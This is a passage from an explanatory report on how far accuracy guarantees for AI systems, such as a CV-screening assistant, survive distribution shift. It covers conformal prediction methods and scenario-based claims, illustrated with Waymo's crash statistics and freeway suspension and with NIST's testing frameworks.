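Chen and colleagues then deliberately broke the assumption of exchangeability. They set thresholds for answers from small open models using either the GPT-4 claims that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled or claims from the same model that wrote the test answers. With the GPT-4 claims, factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was clearest in mathematics. Some scoring methods still met the target for one model, but they deleted many more true claims to do so and were less reliable with other models. People labelled the GPT-4 claims and gpt-5-nano labelled the others, so different labelling standards may explain part of the drop.

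The software company could realistically face this kind of change because it rents its model. If the developer replaces the model with a new version, the assistant will make different claims with different confidence, and the old threshold will no longer have a guarantee. The new version may well be more accurate, and the old threshold could then be stricter than necessary, but the company would have to label new cases to find out.

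In a harsher test, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with false ones. They had gpt-5-nano write these distractors to resemble mistakes a model might plausibly make, and kept only those that the model accepted as something it could have written. Factuality fell sharply as the share of distractors rose. The test gives a poor estimate of ordinary losses, because few real systems will suddenly start getting a quarter of their true claims wrong, and these errors were selected to be hard to spot. But it does show that the guarantee depends on errors matching those in the calibration set in number and kind. The filter's threshold is set for those errors and does not adjust when there are more.

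The obvious remedy is to put distractors in the calibration set too. When a quarter of the test claims were replaced with distractors, this brought factuality back up to the target if distractors made up at least a quarter of the calibration set, but not if they made up only 10%. But the new threshold was so strict that many more answers came out empty. A provider that prepares for distractors this way applies the stricter threshold to every answer, including those for which nothing has gone wrong.

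Most of the models in these experiments are small, and current leading models make fewer mistakes. The filter would have less to delete from their answers, so it would probably remove less useful content. The proof still requires matching calibration cases, however good the model is.

### Choosing between whole answers

Later researchers have tried to keep more of the useful content. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) object that deleting claims from a finished answer can leave it incoherent or incomplete, especially when the claims depend on each other, like the steps of a proof. Their method generates several whole answers and chooses among them. A second model scores each claim assuming the earlier ones are correct, and the answer's score is the product of its claims' scores. For example, an answer with five claims scored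 at 0.9 each gets a score of 0.59. The system picks at random from the answers above a calibrated threshold. It can also reply that it doesn't know, which always counts as true. This option has a small fixed weight, so the system chooses it more often when few answers pass.

They compared this with their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's method on 682 biographies and 500 MATH problems. Llama-3.3-70B generated 20 answers per question, GPT-4o scored the claims, and GPT-5.4 labelled them true or false and judged how useful the final answers were. Both methods met their factuality targets.

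In mathematics, whole answers had a clear advantage. At targets of 60% and above, deleting claims left a very large share of solutions incomplete. The new method lost less, and at higher targets the solutions it gave were more likely to be complete. The results for biographies were closer. GPT-5.4, the judge, preferred the new method's biographies when the method produced one. But it rated the method lower overall, because the method refused more often and GPT-5.4 preferred a heavily cut biography to none. Emmenegger and colleagues caution that real users might see this differently. For a recruiter, a summary with half its facts missing might be worse than a refusal, because it looks finished.

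The biographies that the new method wrote were also slightly more likely to contain a false claim than those from the older method. The guarantee allows this because it counts refusals as true. If a system refuses 40 of every 100 requests and meets a 90% target, up to 10 of its 60 answers, or about 17%, can contain something false.

The method from Emmenegger and colleagues improves on the half-empty answers that Chen and colleagues criticised. However, its proof assumes exchangeability, as the older ones do, and its calibration and test questions came from the same datasets, so it offers no protection when the questions or the model's errors change.

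## Can a guarantee hold for each kind of case and after conditions change?

A system can meet a coverage guarantee exactly and still serve one group badly. Suppose the vacancy-matching feature includes the right vacancy for 95% of applicants with steady careers but only 45% of career changers. If nine applicants in ten have steady careers, overall coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45%, or 90%. The company has met its target, even though the feature misses the right vacancy for 55% of career changers.

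A guarantee like this is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over all cases. A conditional guarantee holds within stated groups or under stated conditions. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25, as long as they are right often enough for everyone else.

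### Why no method can promise 90% for every CV

The best guarantee would hold for every input, so each applicant could count on 90%. Vladimir Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful method can offer this for all distributions. The proof applies when every exact input has probability zero, which is nearly true of CVs because hardly any two are identical. To meet the guarantee, a method that predicts a number such as blood pressure would have to give ranges that are infinitely long on average. In the vacancy example, the method would have to include each of the five vacancies in at least 90% of its sets, whatever the CV said.

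A method can meet the requirement by returning all five vacancies for a random 90% of applications and none for the others. Every applicant then has a 90% chance of coverage, but the sets contain no information about any applicant.

The calibration set contains no other copy of the new CV, so the method has to learn from similar CVs. Without an assumption about the distribution, the new CV could behave differently from all of them. Statisticians who assume that similar inputs have similar answers can approach conditional coverage as the number of cases grows, but the assumption may be false. The problem also disappears if inputs repeat. For example, if the assistant saw only one of ten job codes instead of a CV, the company could calibrate each code separately.

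A guarantee for every sizeable group might be enough in practice. Barber and colleagues consider guaranteeing 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, however the group is defined. A crude way to meet this guarantee is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. The system then misses 0.5% of all cases, so even if every miss fell in one group of 10%, that group's miss rate would be 5%. But 99.5% coverage generally requires much larger prediction sets than 95% coverage, and the paper's main theorem is that no method can do substantially better.

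It is difficult to guarantee performance for every group if a group can be defined in any way. Suppose a system has a miss rate of 1% on applicants' CVs. Somebody could collect all the CVs it gets wrong, add others until the group makes up 10% of applicants, and find a miss rate of 10% within that group. Without assumptions about the distribution, a method can't rule out that such a group exists.

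### Guarantees for groups named in advance

The company can avoid this problem by naming the groups first. If they don't overlap, it can calibrate each one separately, which statisticians call Mondrian conformal prediction. Career changers then get a threshold based only on other career changers, and the argument about ranks holds within each group as it did for the whole.

Each group needs its own labelled cases. Among 99 randomly chosen applications, about ten come from career changers. With ten scores, the threshold for 90% coverage is the highest score, and coverage has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 for 99 cases. With eight scores or fewer, the assistant has to return every vacancy. To get 99 career changers, the company would have to label about 990 random applications or draw its sample from career changers alone.

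Groups often overlap, since an applicant can be a career changer over 50 who sent a scanned CV. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for each group and use the most cautious one that applies. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, object that this method can produce far larger prediction sets than necessary and may be impractical to compute.

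Their own method assigns each group an amount, and an applicant's threshold is the sum of the amounts for all the groups they belong to. The method chooses the amounts that minimize a total penalty, adding 0.9 for each unit by which a calibration score is above its threshold and 0.1 for each unit by which it is below. The total is lowest when about nine scores in ten are at or below their thresholds, and because each group has its own amount, this has to be true within every group.

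The new application takes part in the calculation too. For each vacancy in turn, the method assumes that it is the right one, adds the resulting score to the calibration scores and works out the amounts again. The vacancy goes into the prediction set if its score is no higher than the threshold. With m groups, n calibration cases and no ties, coverage in a group G that makes up a share P(G) of cases satisfies:

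1 − α ≤ coverage in G ≤ 1 − α + m / ((n + 1) × P(G))

Suppose the company names ten groups, has 999 calibration cases and wants 90% coverage. In a group containing half of all applicants, coverage is between 90% and 92%. In a group containing a tenth of them, it could be anywhere from 90% to 100%, and the company would need 9,999 cases to bring the upper limit down to 91%. Coverage above the target does no direct harm, but the sets may be larger than necessary. A randomised version of the method gives exactly 90%. As with ordinary conformal prediction, these figures are averages over calibration sets, so with one company's calibration set, coverage in a small group can still fall below 90%.

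Group guarantees also protect against some changes in conditions. If the sets cover 90% of career changers and 90% of everyone else, they cover 90% of the hospital's applicants whatever the mix, as long as the applicants within each group resemble those in the calibration set. Gibbs and colleagues extend this to any chosen family of covariate shifts, such as gradual moves towards older applicants. An exact guarantee is impossible for very rich families, but the method can estimate the coverage under each shift.

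Whoever uses the method chooses the groups. Here that is the provider, so an employer has no guarantee for a group that the provider didn't name. The assistant must also be able to tell which groups each applicant belongs to, because the threshold depends on those groups. It can recognise a career change from a CV, but usually not a disability.

The company might try to avoid choosing by making the guarantee hold for every cluster of similar CVs. Software can represent each CV as a list of numbers, often between 384 and 1,024, and a cluster is then all the CVs within some distance of a point. Barber and colleagues show, for a slightly stricter form of the guarantee, that covering every cluster is no better than allowing arbitrary groups when the list has more than twice as many numbers as there are labelled cases. This would apply to a company with 500 labelled CVs and lists of 1,024 numbers.

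Researchers have begun to apply the method to language models. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, generate several answers to each question and vary the threshold for accepting an answer with features of the question. In a simulation with ten levels of difficulty, a single threshold missed more often than the 10% target on hard questions and less often on easy ones, while the variable threshold stayed close to the target at every level. The variable threshold can also make the sets of accepted answers smaller on average, because easy questions no longer need a threshold that suits hard ones. The paper adds a certificate for the developer's particular calibration set, but it covers only the average over all questions.

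### Giving some calibration cases more weight

Suppose the company has 1,000 calibration applications, 100 of them from career changers, and sells the feature to the hospital, where half of the applicants are career changers. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each calibration score by the likelihood ratio of the new setting to the old, as the earlier hospital calculation did for test cases. Career changers get a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and everyone else gets 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The assistant then goes up the sorted list of scores until it has passed 90% of the total weight. The total includes the new application's own weight, which the method places at the top of the list because its score is unknown.

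This restores the full 90% guarantee if the likelihood ratios are correct and p(y|x) has not changed. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) uses the same strategy for label shift, with weights based on the answers. But *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) explains that the weights make coverage more variable. A common rule of thumb estimates the effective number of cases by summing the weights, squaring that sum, and dividing it by the sum of the squared weights. For the hospital, this gives about 360 instead of 1,000.

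The company also has to estimate the ratios. It can train a classifier to tell calibration CVs from the new employer's CVs and convert its probabilities into weights. This becomes unreliable for long texts, and it fails visibly when the two settings look very different. If a new application is of a kind 200 times as common at the new employer, its own weight is 200 out of a total of 1,200, or 17%. That is more than the 10% of cases the sets may miss, so the assistant has to return every vacancy. With the network that could identify an X-ray's hospital system more than 99.9% of the time, this would happen for nearly every image.

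*Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (Wang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) avoids part of the problem by assuming that the new setting mixes the same known groups in unknown proportions. A classifier estimates which group each new input comes from, and the method uses these estimates to weight the groups' calibration cases. In tests on detecting false answers from language models, the method caught close to the target share of false answers across different mixes, while the share caught with a standard threshold varied widely. The guarantee requires the classifier's estimates to be right at least on average in every possible setting, and it doesn't cover groups missing from the calibration set.

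None of this helps when the right answers themselves change. In *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), the same four statisticians who studied covariate shift allow any kind of change and limit the resulting loss of coverage. The developer fixes a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, for instance giving old applications less weight than recent ones. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes the guarantee as:

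coverage ≥ 1 − α − the sum of w̃ᵢ × TV(Z, Zⁱ) over all calibration cases i

Here w̃ᵢ is the weight of case i divided by one plus the sum of all the weights. Z is the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and Zⁱ is the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. If the data are exchangeable, the total variation distance between Z and Zⁱ is zero, so the weights do not reduce coverage.

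Suppose 300 calibration applications are from this year, each with a distance of 0.02, and 600 are from three years ago, each with a distance of 0.3. If all have equal weight, the loss could be as much as 20.6 percentage points, so a 90% target guarantees only about 69%. If the older applications have a weight of 0.1, the possible loss falls to 6.6 points and the guarantee rises to about 83%.

As with the earlier limit on the damage from a shift, the company doesn't know these distances, so it can't put the 83% in its instructions for use. The bound is a good reason to prefer recent cases, but an employer can't work out from it how much coverage to expect.

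### Adjusting the threshold as answers arrive

If correct answers keep arriving after release, the system can adjust to its own misses. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a method that sets the threshold from a working error rate and changes that rate a little after every case. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.9 percentage points, which makes the next sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.1 points. Nine successes therefore offset one miss, which matches the company's target of one miss in ten cases.

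With these settings and a starting rate of 10%, the share of misses over T cases can differ from 10% by at most 0.91/(0.01 × T), whatever the distribution of the data and however it changes. That limit is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 after 10,000.

But *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee, because it applies only to the average over the whole stream of cases. Coverage could be poor for a month after a change in the law and be offset by higher coverage later, or it could stay at 45% for career changers throughout. The method also needs the correct answer for each case. Recruiters might correct a wrong vacancy within a day, but an employer rarely finds out whether a rejected applicant would have done the job well.

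### What happens with language models

Weighting is harder for language models because their inputs are long and varied. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) first convert each prompt into a list of 384 numbers intended to capture its meaning. They then train a classifier to tell calibration prompts from prompts in the new setting, and use its probabilities to calculate the weights. To stop the prediction sets from growing to include every answer, they replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight of any calibration prompt. The method needs a batch of prompts from the new setting but not their correct answers.

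The researchers tested this on 17 subjects from the MMLU benchmark, calibrating on one subject and testing on another, which makes 272 ordered pairs. They used 16 openly available models and aimed for 90% coverage on questions with six options. With ordinary conformal prediction, coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs for every model, and on more than half the pairs for several models. The new method raised median coverage for every model and helped most where the shortfall was largest, but it made the prediction sets modestly larger. Coverage on some pairs was still below the target.

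This is consistent with the theory behind the method, whose guarantee again subtracts an unknown total variation distance. The method assumes that prompts with similar meanings have similar conformal scores, which can fail in a subject where the model is confidently wrong. The test covers only multiple-choice questions and older models, such as the Llama-2 series. Lin and colleagues warn against reading larger sets as a sign that the underlying model has become more reliable.

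*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often an ordinary threshold fails after a shift. The study took small language models that choose from a fixed list of options, as in sorting customer messages, and tested them on new topics, new mixes of answers and altered lists. One system answered only when its conformal set contained a single option. Its error rate exceeded the 10% target in 9 to 14 of 27 tests, depending on the model. With a learned risk score and a separately certified threshold, the error rate exceeded the target in 3 to 5 tests.

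The comparison is somewhat unfair to conformal prediction, which guarantees how often the set contains the right answer but not how often single-option sets are right. But even the better system failed some tests, and Saeed and colleagues state that no guarantee is possible for shifts nobody has seen.

### The same model with different settings

Coverage can also collapse when the questions and the model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only quantization and temperature, two settings that operators often adjust after release. Quantization stores the model's internal numbers with less precision so that the model needs less memory. Temperature also changes how the model spreads its confidence over the possible answers.

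Suppose a model gives three answers confidences of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 at a temperature of 1. If the set includes every answer with a confidence of at least 0.15, it contains all three. At a temperature of 0.5, the confidences become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, so the third answer drops out. If that answer is correct, the set now misses it, even though the model still ranks the answers in the same order.

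The audit covered eight small models, with about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, and twelve combinations of three levels of precision and four temperatures. For the main test, the researchers ran every model with 4-bit numbers and a temperature of 0.5, and calibrated it under each of the twelve combinations. The target was 90%. The table gives averages over the eight models for three of the four benchmarks, and its last column uses each model's worst calibration setting.

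| Benchmark | Calibrated with the same settings | With other settings, on average | With the worst other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a developer who calibrated under the wrong settings would have missed the right answer more than a third of the time on average. On the fourth benchmark, MobileActions, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target.

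The MMLU-Pro result comes from the most sensitive conditions in the study, since low temperatures caused the largest losses. When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the 4-bit precision but averaged over all four temperatures in use, mean coverage with mismatched settings was 84.2%. Individual models could still do very badly. On DBpedia-14, coverage with the worst settings was 22% for one model and 89% for another. The researchers found no simple rule for predicting which changes do harm, and some changes raised coverage above the target.

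A developer that knows the possible settings can calibrate for each one and always use the most cautious threshold. This method met the target again in nearly all cases, but it produced larger sets. The software company may control the temperature of its rented model, but the model's developer could change the precision without telling anyone.

### When the assistant itself changes the applicants

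Applicants who adapt to the assistant make the problem harder, because each new threshold or retrained model can change the distribution again. L, the sensitivity from the discussion of adaptive users, measures how strong this reaction is. Mahrous and Di Pietro study what conformal prediction can guarantee once repeated retraining has settled on a stable model. They prove that if L is 1 or more, no procedure with a finite number of cases can guarantee both the target coverage and informative sets in every environment with that sensitivity.

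Their proof uses two environments that look almost the same in the data but settle at opposite extremes. For example, a model might forecast the share of new staff who will do well. In one environment, the true rate is always 0.1 percentage points above the forecast, up to a ceiling of 99.9%. In the other, it is always 0.1 points below, down to 0.1%. Retraining pushes the forecast up to 99.9% in the first and down to 0.1% in the second, so the only informative set with 90% coverage is "will do well" in the first and "will not" in the second. If the forecast is 60%, the true rates are 60.1% and 59.9%, and nobody can tell them apart with data on 1,000 new staff. More data would reveal the difference, but another pair of environments with a smaller gap would cause the same problem.

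The theorem shows that no procedure works in every environment with a high L, though the method may still work in some. It concerns prediction sets rather than probabilities. For probabilities, Mahrous and Di Pietro point to a result by Juan Perdomo that a model can match its stated probabilities to observed frequencies in many subgroups, however strong the feedback.

A guarantee is possible when L is below 1, but the number of cases it requires grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². Compared with L = 0, it requires 4 times as many cases at L = 0.5 and 100 times as many at L = 0.9. In the earlier hiring forecast, managers' reactions raised the success rate by one point for every four points of forecast, so L was 0.25 and a guarantee would require about 1.8 times as many cases.

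The company needs more data because feedback magnifies errors in its estimate. If it misjudges the underlying success rate by one percentage point, the stable rate is off by 1/(1 − L) points, which is two points at L = 0.5 and ten at L = 0.9. To keep the stable rate as accurate as it would be without feedback, the company must estimate the underlying rate two or ten times as precisely, and ten times the precision takes 100 times the data.

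These factors describe how data needs scale, so actual counts can differ. In simulations with L between 0 and 0.7, the number of cases needed was roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97. It rose from about 200 without feedback (L = 0) to about 1,300 at L = 0.7, a sixfold increase, whereas the factor 1/(1 − L)² alone would give an elevenfold one. Reaching the better rate also requires a well-behaved error measure, and the researchers' more general procedure may need up to 1/(1 − L)³ times as many cases.

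They also tested the approach on real credit data with simulated borrowers who changed their details in response to the model. With a threshold set on the original data, coverage fell well below 90% as the borrowers reacted more strongly. Coverage stayed close to 90% when they retrained the model repeatedly, fixed the final version and only then collected new calibration cases, although the prediction ranges became much wider. The guarantee is still marginal, so coverage for career changers could remain at 45% even after the system had settled.

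If L is 1 or more, Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend weakening the feedback instead of collecting more data. An employer could give the assistant's verdict less influence over who gets an interview, so applicants would gain less from tailoring their CVs to it. The researchers suggest estimating L in a pilot before release, but a small pilot of CV screening will probably underestimate it, because few applicants will have adapted yet.

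## Can a claim be tied to named scenarios instead?

The conformal guarantees depend on how future cases relate to the calibration cases, and a provider seldom knows this relationship. A provider can avoid part of this problem by making a scenario-based claim, which covers only situations that the provider has described and tested. The software company could declare 95% for applicants with steady careers and state that it did not design the assistant for career changers. The hospital group would then see that the claim leaves out half of its applicants.

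Developers of driverless cars already work in roughly this way.

### Where a car may drive itself

A driverless car has an operational design domain, the written set of conditions its makers designed it for, such as types of road, speeds, weather and light. The domain may differ from place to place. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, reports that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. Freeways were in the domain in Phoenix, for example, but not in Atlanta.

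The developer then breaks the domain down into scenarios, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. Each scenario leaves some values open, such as the car's speed, the pedestrian's distance and the light, and testers sample many combinations of them. They run most of these in simulation, where they can repeat a near-collision thousands of times without risk. They also need a pass criterion, preferably set before the tests. Waymo compares its software with a model of a sober driver who is looking at the hazard, which is a stricter standard than average human driving because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

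The car must also detect when it is about to leave its domain, for instance because fog is closing in, and do something safe, such as pulling over. Waymo's cars can contact remote staff for help interpreting an unusual situation.

Scenario tests can cover events that are too rare to wait for. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes involving human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the company's software driving. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. But a collection of human crashes would hardly include mistakes that people rarely make, even if a driverless car made them often.

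### What a clean record supports

As with repeated attacks, the chance of completing n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, where p is now the system's failure rate. A system that fails 1% of the time would complete 300 trials without a failure with probability 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. For other numbers of trials without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials.

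One failure raises the requirement from about 300 trials to about 470. The trials must also be independent. If the software company runs its assistant 300 times on the same CV, it learns a lot about how the assistant handles that CV but almost nothing about how it handles others.

The more scenarios a company tests, the more trials each one needs. Suppose the company tests 20 scenarios 300 times each and sees no failures. Each result supports a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence, but if all 20 true rates were just above 1%, about one scenario on average would still pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all 20 together, the company would need about 600 trials without a failure in each, or 12,000 in total.

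Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied the same arithmetic to cars. With confidence level C and reliability R, the chance of getting through one mile without a failure, the number of failure-free miles needed is:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. By the same method, one death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate a rate of this size to within 20%, researchers would need to observe 96 deaths, which would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

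Injuries are easier to study than deaths because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, about four million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars do no worse. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show by test-driving alone that their cars were safe from fatal crashes. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, close to the RAND figure, but the company publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it considers the mileage too small.

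### What Waymo's 82% covers

Waymo does have enough miles to compare injuries. The Fortune article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's finding that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over those miles. It also reports that California had just declared the cars an "imminent hazard" on freeways.

In Waymo's own analysis, its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 crashes instead of the 1,023 expected at the human rate. The benchmark uses police reports and mileage data from the counties where Waymo operates, with more weight on the areas where it drives most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) had already used this approach in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed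 study of the first 56.7 million miles. They matched vehicle types, road types and locations.

Waymo adjusts the human injury crash rate upward because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. Allowing for chance variation in a count of 182 crashes, Waymo's rate is between about 0.58 and 0.78, far below the human rate with or without the adjustment. This is strong evidence that, on surface streets in five cities, the fleet had a far lower injury crash rate than the people driving there.

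The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, also found a large reduction. It counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. The city results in ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) look quite different from Waymo's.

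| City | Waymo's analysis (injury crashes) | Insurance institute's study (crashes) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |

San Francisco has the largest reduction in one study and the smallest in the other. The studies cover different amounts of driving and probably count different crashes. In Waymo's analysis, most of the difference between the percentages for San Francisco and Phoenix comes from the human benchmark, which is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's cars have similar injury-crash rates in the two cities, at 0.67 in San Francisco and 0.56 in Phoenix.

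The reduction varies by type of crash as well. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The counts cover crashes regardless of fault, so they include those in which another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind.

### Why it gave no warning about freeways

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's reason, "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". These had continued despite restrictions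 and corrections after similar incidents on 18 May.

Nobody could have learned of this problem from the 82%, because Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. The company had driven too few miles on them for the results to be statistically meaningful. It treats new places the same way. Waymo (2025) explains in its release notes that it left Atlanta and Mountain View out of an earlier comparison because it had driven too few miles there. This is statistically sound, but it means the conditions in which the cars have the least experience are the last to be included in the figure.

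Including freeways would not have helped much, because the metric counts only crashes with injuries. A car that drives into a closure and hits nobody is not counted. Even ten more injury crashes at roadworks would have lowered the overall reduction only from about 82% to 81%. The figure also combines results from many software releases. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that constant changes to the software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles.

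To show that its cars are safe enough, Waymo relies on separate tests of every release and a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. It does not offer the 82% as proof. That figure is about injuries on surface streets, so it would be a mistake to apply it to driving in general.

An operational design domain makes the incident easier to classify. The car has to handle closures correctly if they are inside the domain, or recognise them and stay out if they are not, and three cars did neither. A claim about this scenario would state how many closures the software encountered in testing, of what kinds, and how many it entered. California is now asking for something similar, as Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they may return. The state could also withdraw one part of the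 domain and leave the rest, and Waymo still provides more than half a million rides a week on surface streets.

The case supports scenario testing less than this may suggest. Construction closures were a known problem after May. Waymo made corrections and gradually resumed freeway rides from late July, but its cars still entered closures in November. Presumably the corrections worked for some kinds of closure but not all.

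### Tasks, languages and users instead of roads

A provider can describe the operating conditions for a system built on a general-purpose model much as one would describe the roads and weather for an automated driving system.

| Part of the description | Driverless car | CV assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Where it works | Surface streets in named cities | Verdicts on applications for named kinds of job |
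| Conditions | Rain, darkness, roadworks | Language, file type, length |
| Equipment | Sensors and software release | Model version, instructions, database link |
| Other people | Drivers, cyclists, police | Applicants and recruiters |
| Fallback | Pull over or ask remote staff | Pass the CV on without a verdict |

*Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues, 2025) offers an example closer to software of this kind, a standard form for models that read factory sensors. The developer defines the domain by setting an acceptable range for each sensor or by estimating where the training data were dense. The developer then catalogues scenarios, preferably from real machines or production batches, and adds simulated faults where real ones are scarce. The form reports every metric for every scenario, with simulated faults at several levels of severity, so a reader can see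 where performance starts to fail.

Windmann and colleagues tried the form on a model that predicts penicillin concentration in a simulated fermentation tank. Most of the work went into organising the data and scenarios beforehand. They link the form's fields to the AI Act, but warn that the form is not enough for a high-risk system because it documents only the model. The software company could borrow the idea of severity by testing scanned CVs with 1%, 5% and 20% of the words misread.

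Most changes to text have no such scale. A car that brakes in time at 30 and at 50 kilometres per hour will probably do so at 40, but two wordings of a request have no comparable midpoint. Su and colleagues changed models' scores by tens of points with a single separator character. A few tested wordings are therefore weaker evidence about untested wordings than a few tested speeds are about the speeds between them.

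### Three ways to test one application

In the pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, NIST (2025) tested generative AI applications in three everyday scenarios that stood in for more serious risks. In the first, an application had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot, which represented protecting private or dangerous information. In the second, it planned meals around a user's dietary needs, which represented the risks of personalisation. In the third, it planned travel, where it might confidently invent a landmark or a route.

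NIST tested the applications at three levels. Model testing used a fixed list of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for ordinary purposes, such as planning a meal. An application broke its rules if it revealed a plot twist, but also if it withheld harmless information about the actors.

Annotators and testers answered questions about the resulting conversations, and NIST combined the answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. These are its example results for validity and reliability:

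| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications because each did a different task. The differences within each row are more informative. Application A looked almost free of risk with fixed prompts but not with people. Application C did worst with fixed prompts and best in field testing. The overall score in each row is the worst of the three levels. Averaging them would have given C a score of about 4.2.

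The pilot was small, with only eight prompts in the meal planner's fixed list, and NIST has yet to add measures of uncertainty. Even with written rules, annotators often found it hard to decide whether an application had broken one. In the uncalibrated judgments, they found 185 violations and 445 cases without one, and could not tell in another 111. After the testing, NIST also chose which questions would count towards the score, a step it hopes to build into the design in future. If a provider did the same with a declared figure, it could pick the questions on which its product had done well.

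NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) proposes a more general method. The name combines "test, evaluation, verification and validation" with "decathlon". In four stages, an organisation turns its own objectives into an assessment made up of Events and Tools. These produce data on Blocks, the framework's term for pieces related to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. NIST published the draft in August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. An employer could use the framework to test what matters in its own recruitment. But because each organisation designs its own assessment, two providers could both follow the framework and report results that are not comparable.

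### Who chooses the scenarios, and what do they leave out?

A narrow domain can make a product look accurate by leaving the difficult work to the customer. The software company can raise its figure from 92% to 95% without changing the software, by removing career changers from the domain. This is honest if the instructions state the exclusion and the assistant does pass those applicants to a recruiter, but recruiters at the hospital would then have to read half of the applications unaided.

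Other people could choose the scenarios, but each has a limited view. Regulators learn of relevant scenarios from incidents, often after harm has occurred. Employers know their own applicants but not the model's weaknesses. Together they would probably find more problems than any one of them alone.

However good the list is, some requests will fall outside it. Let u be their share of all requests, and b the highest failure rate in any tested scenario. Without any information about the untested requests, the worst assumption is that they all fail, so:

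overall failure rate ≤ (1 − u) × b + u

If the tested scenarios cover 90% of requests and fail at most 1% of the time, the overall failure rate could still be as high as 10.9%, because the untested 10% of requests could all fail.

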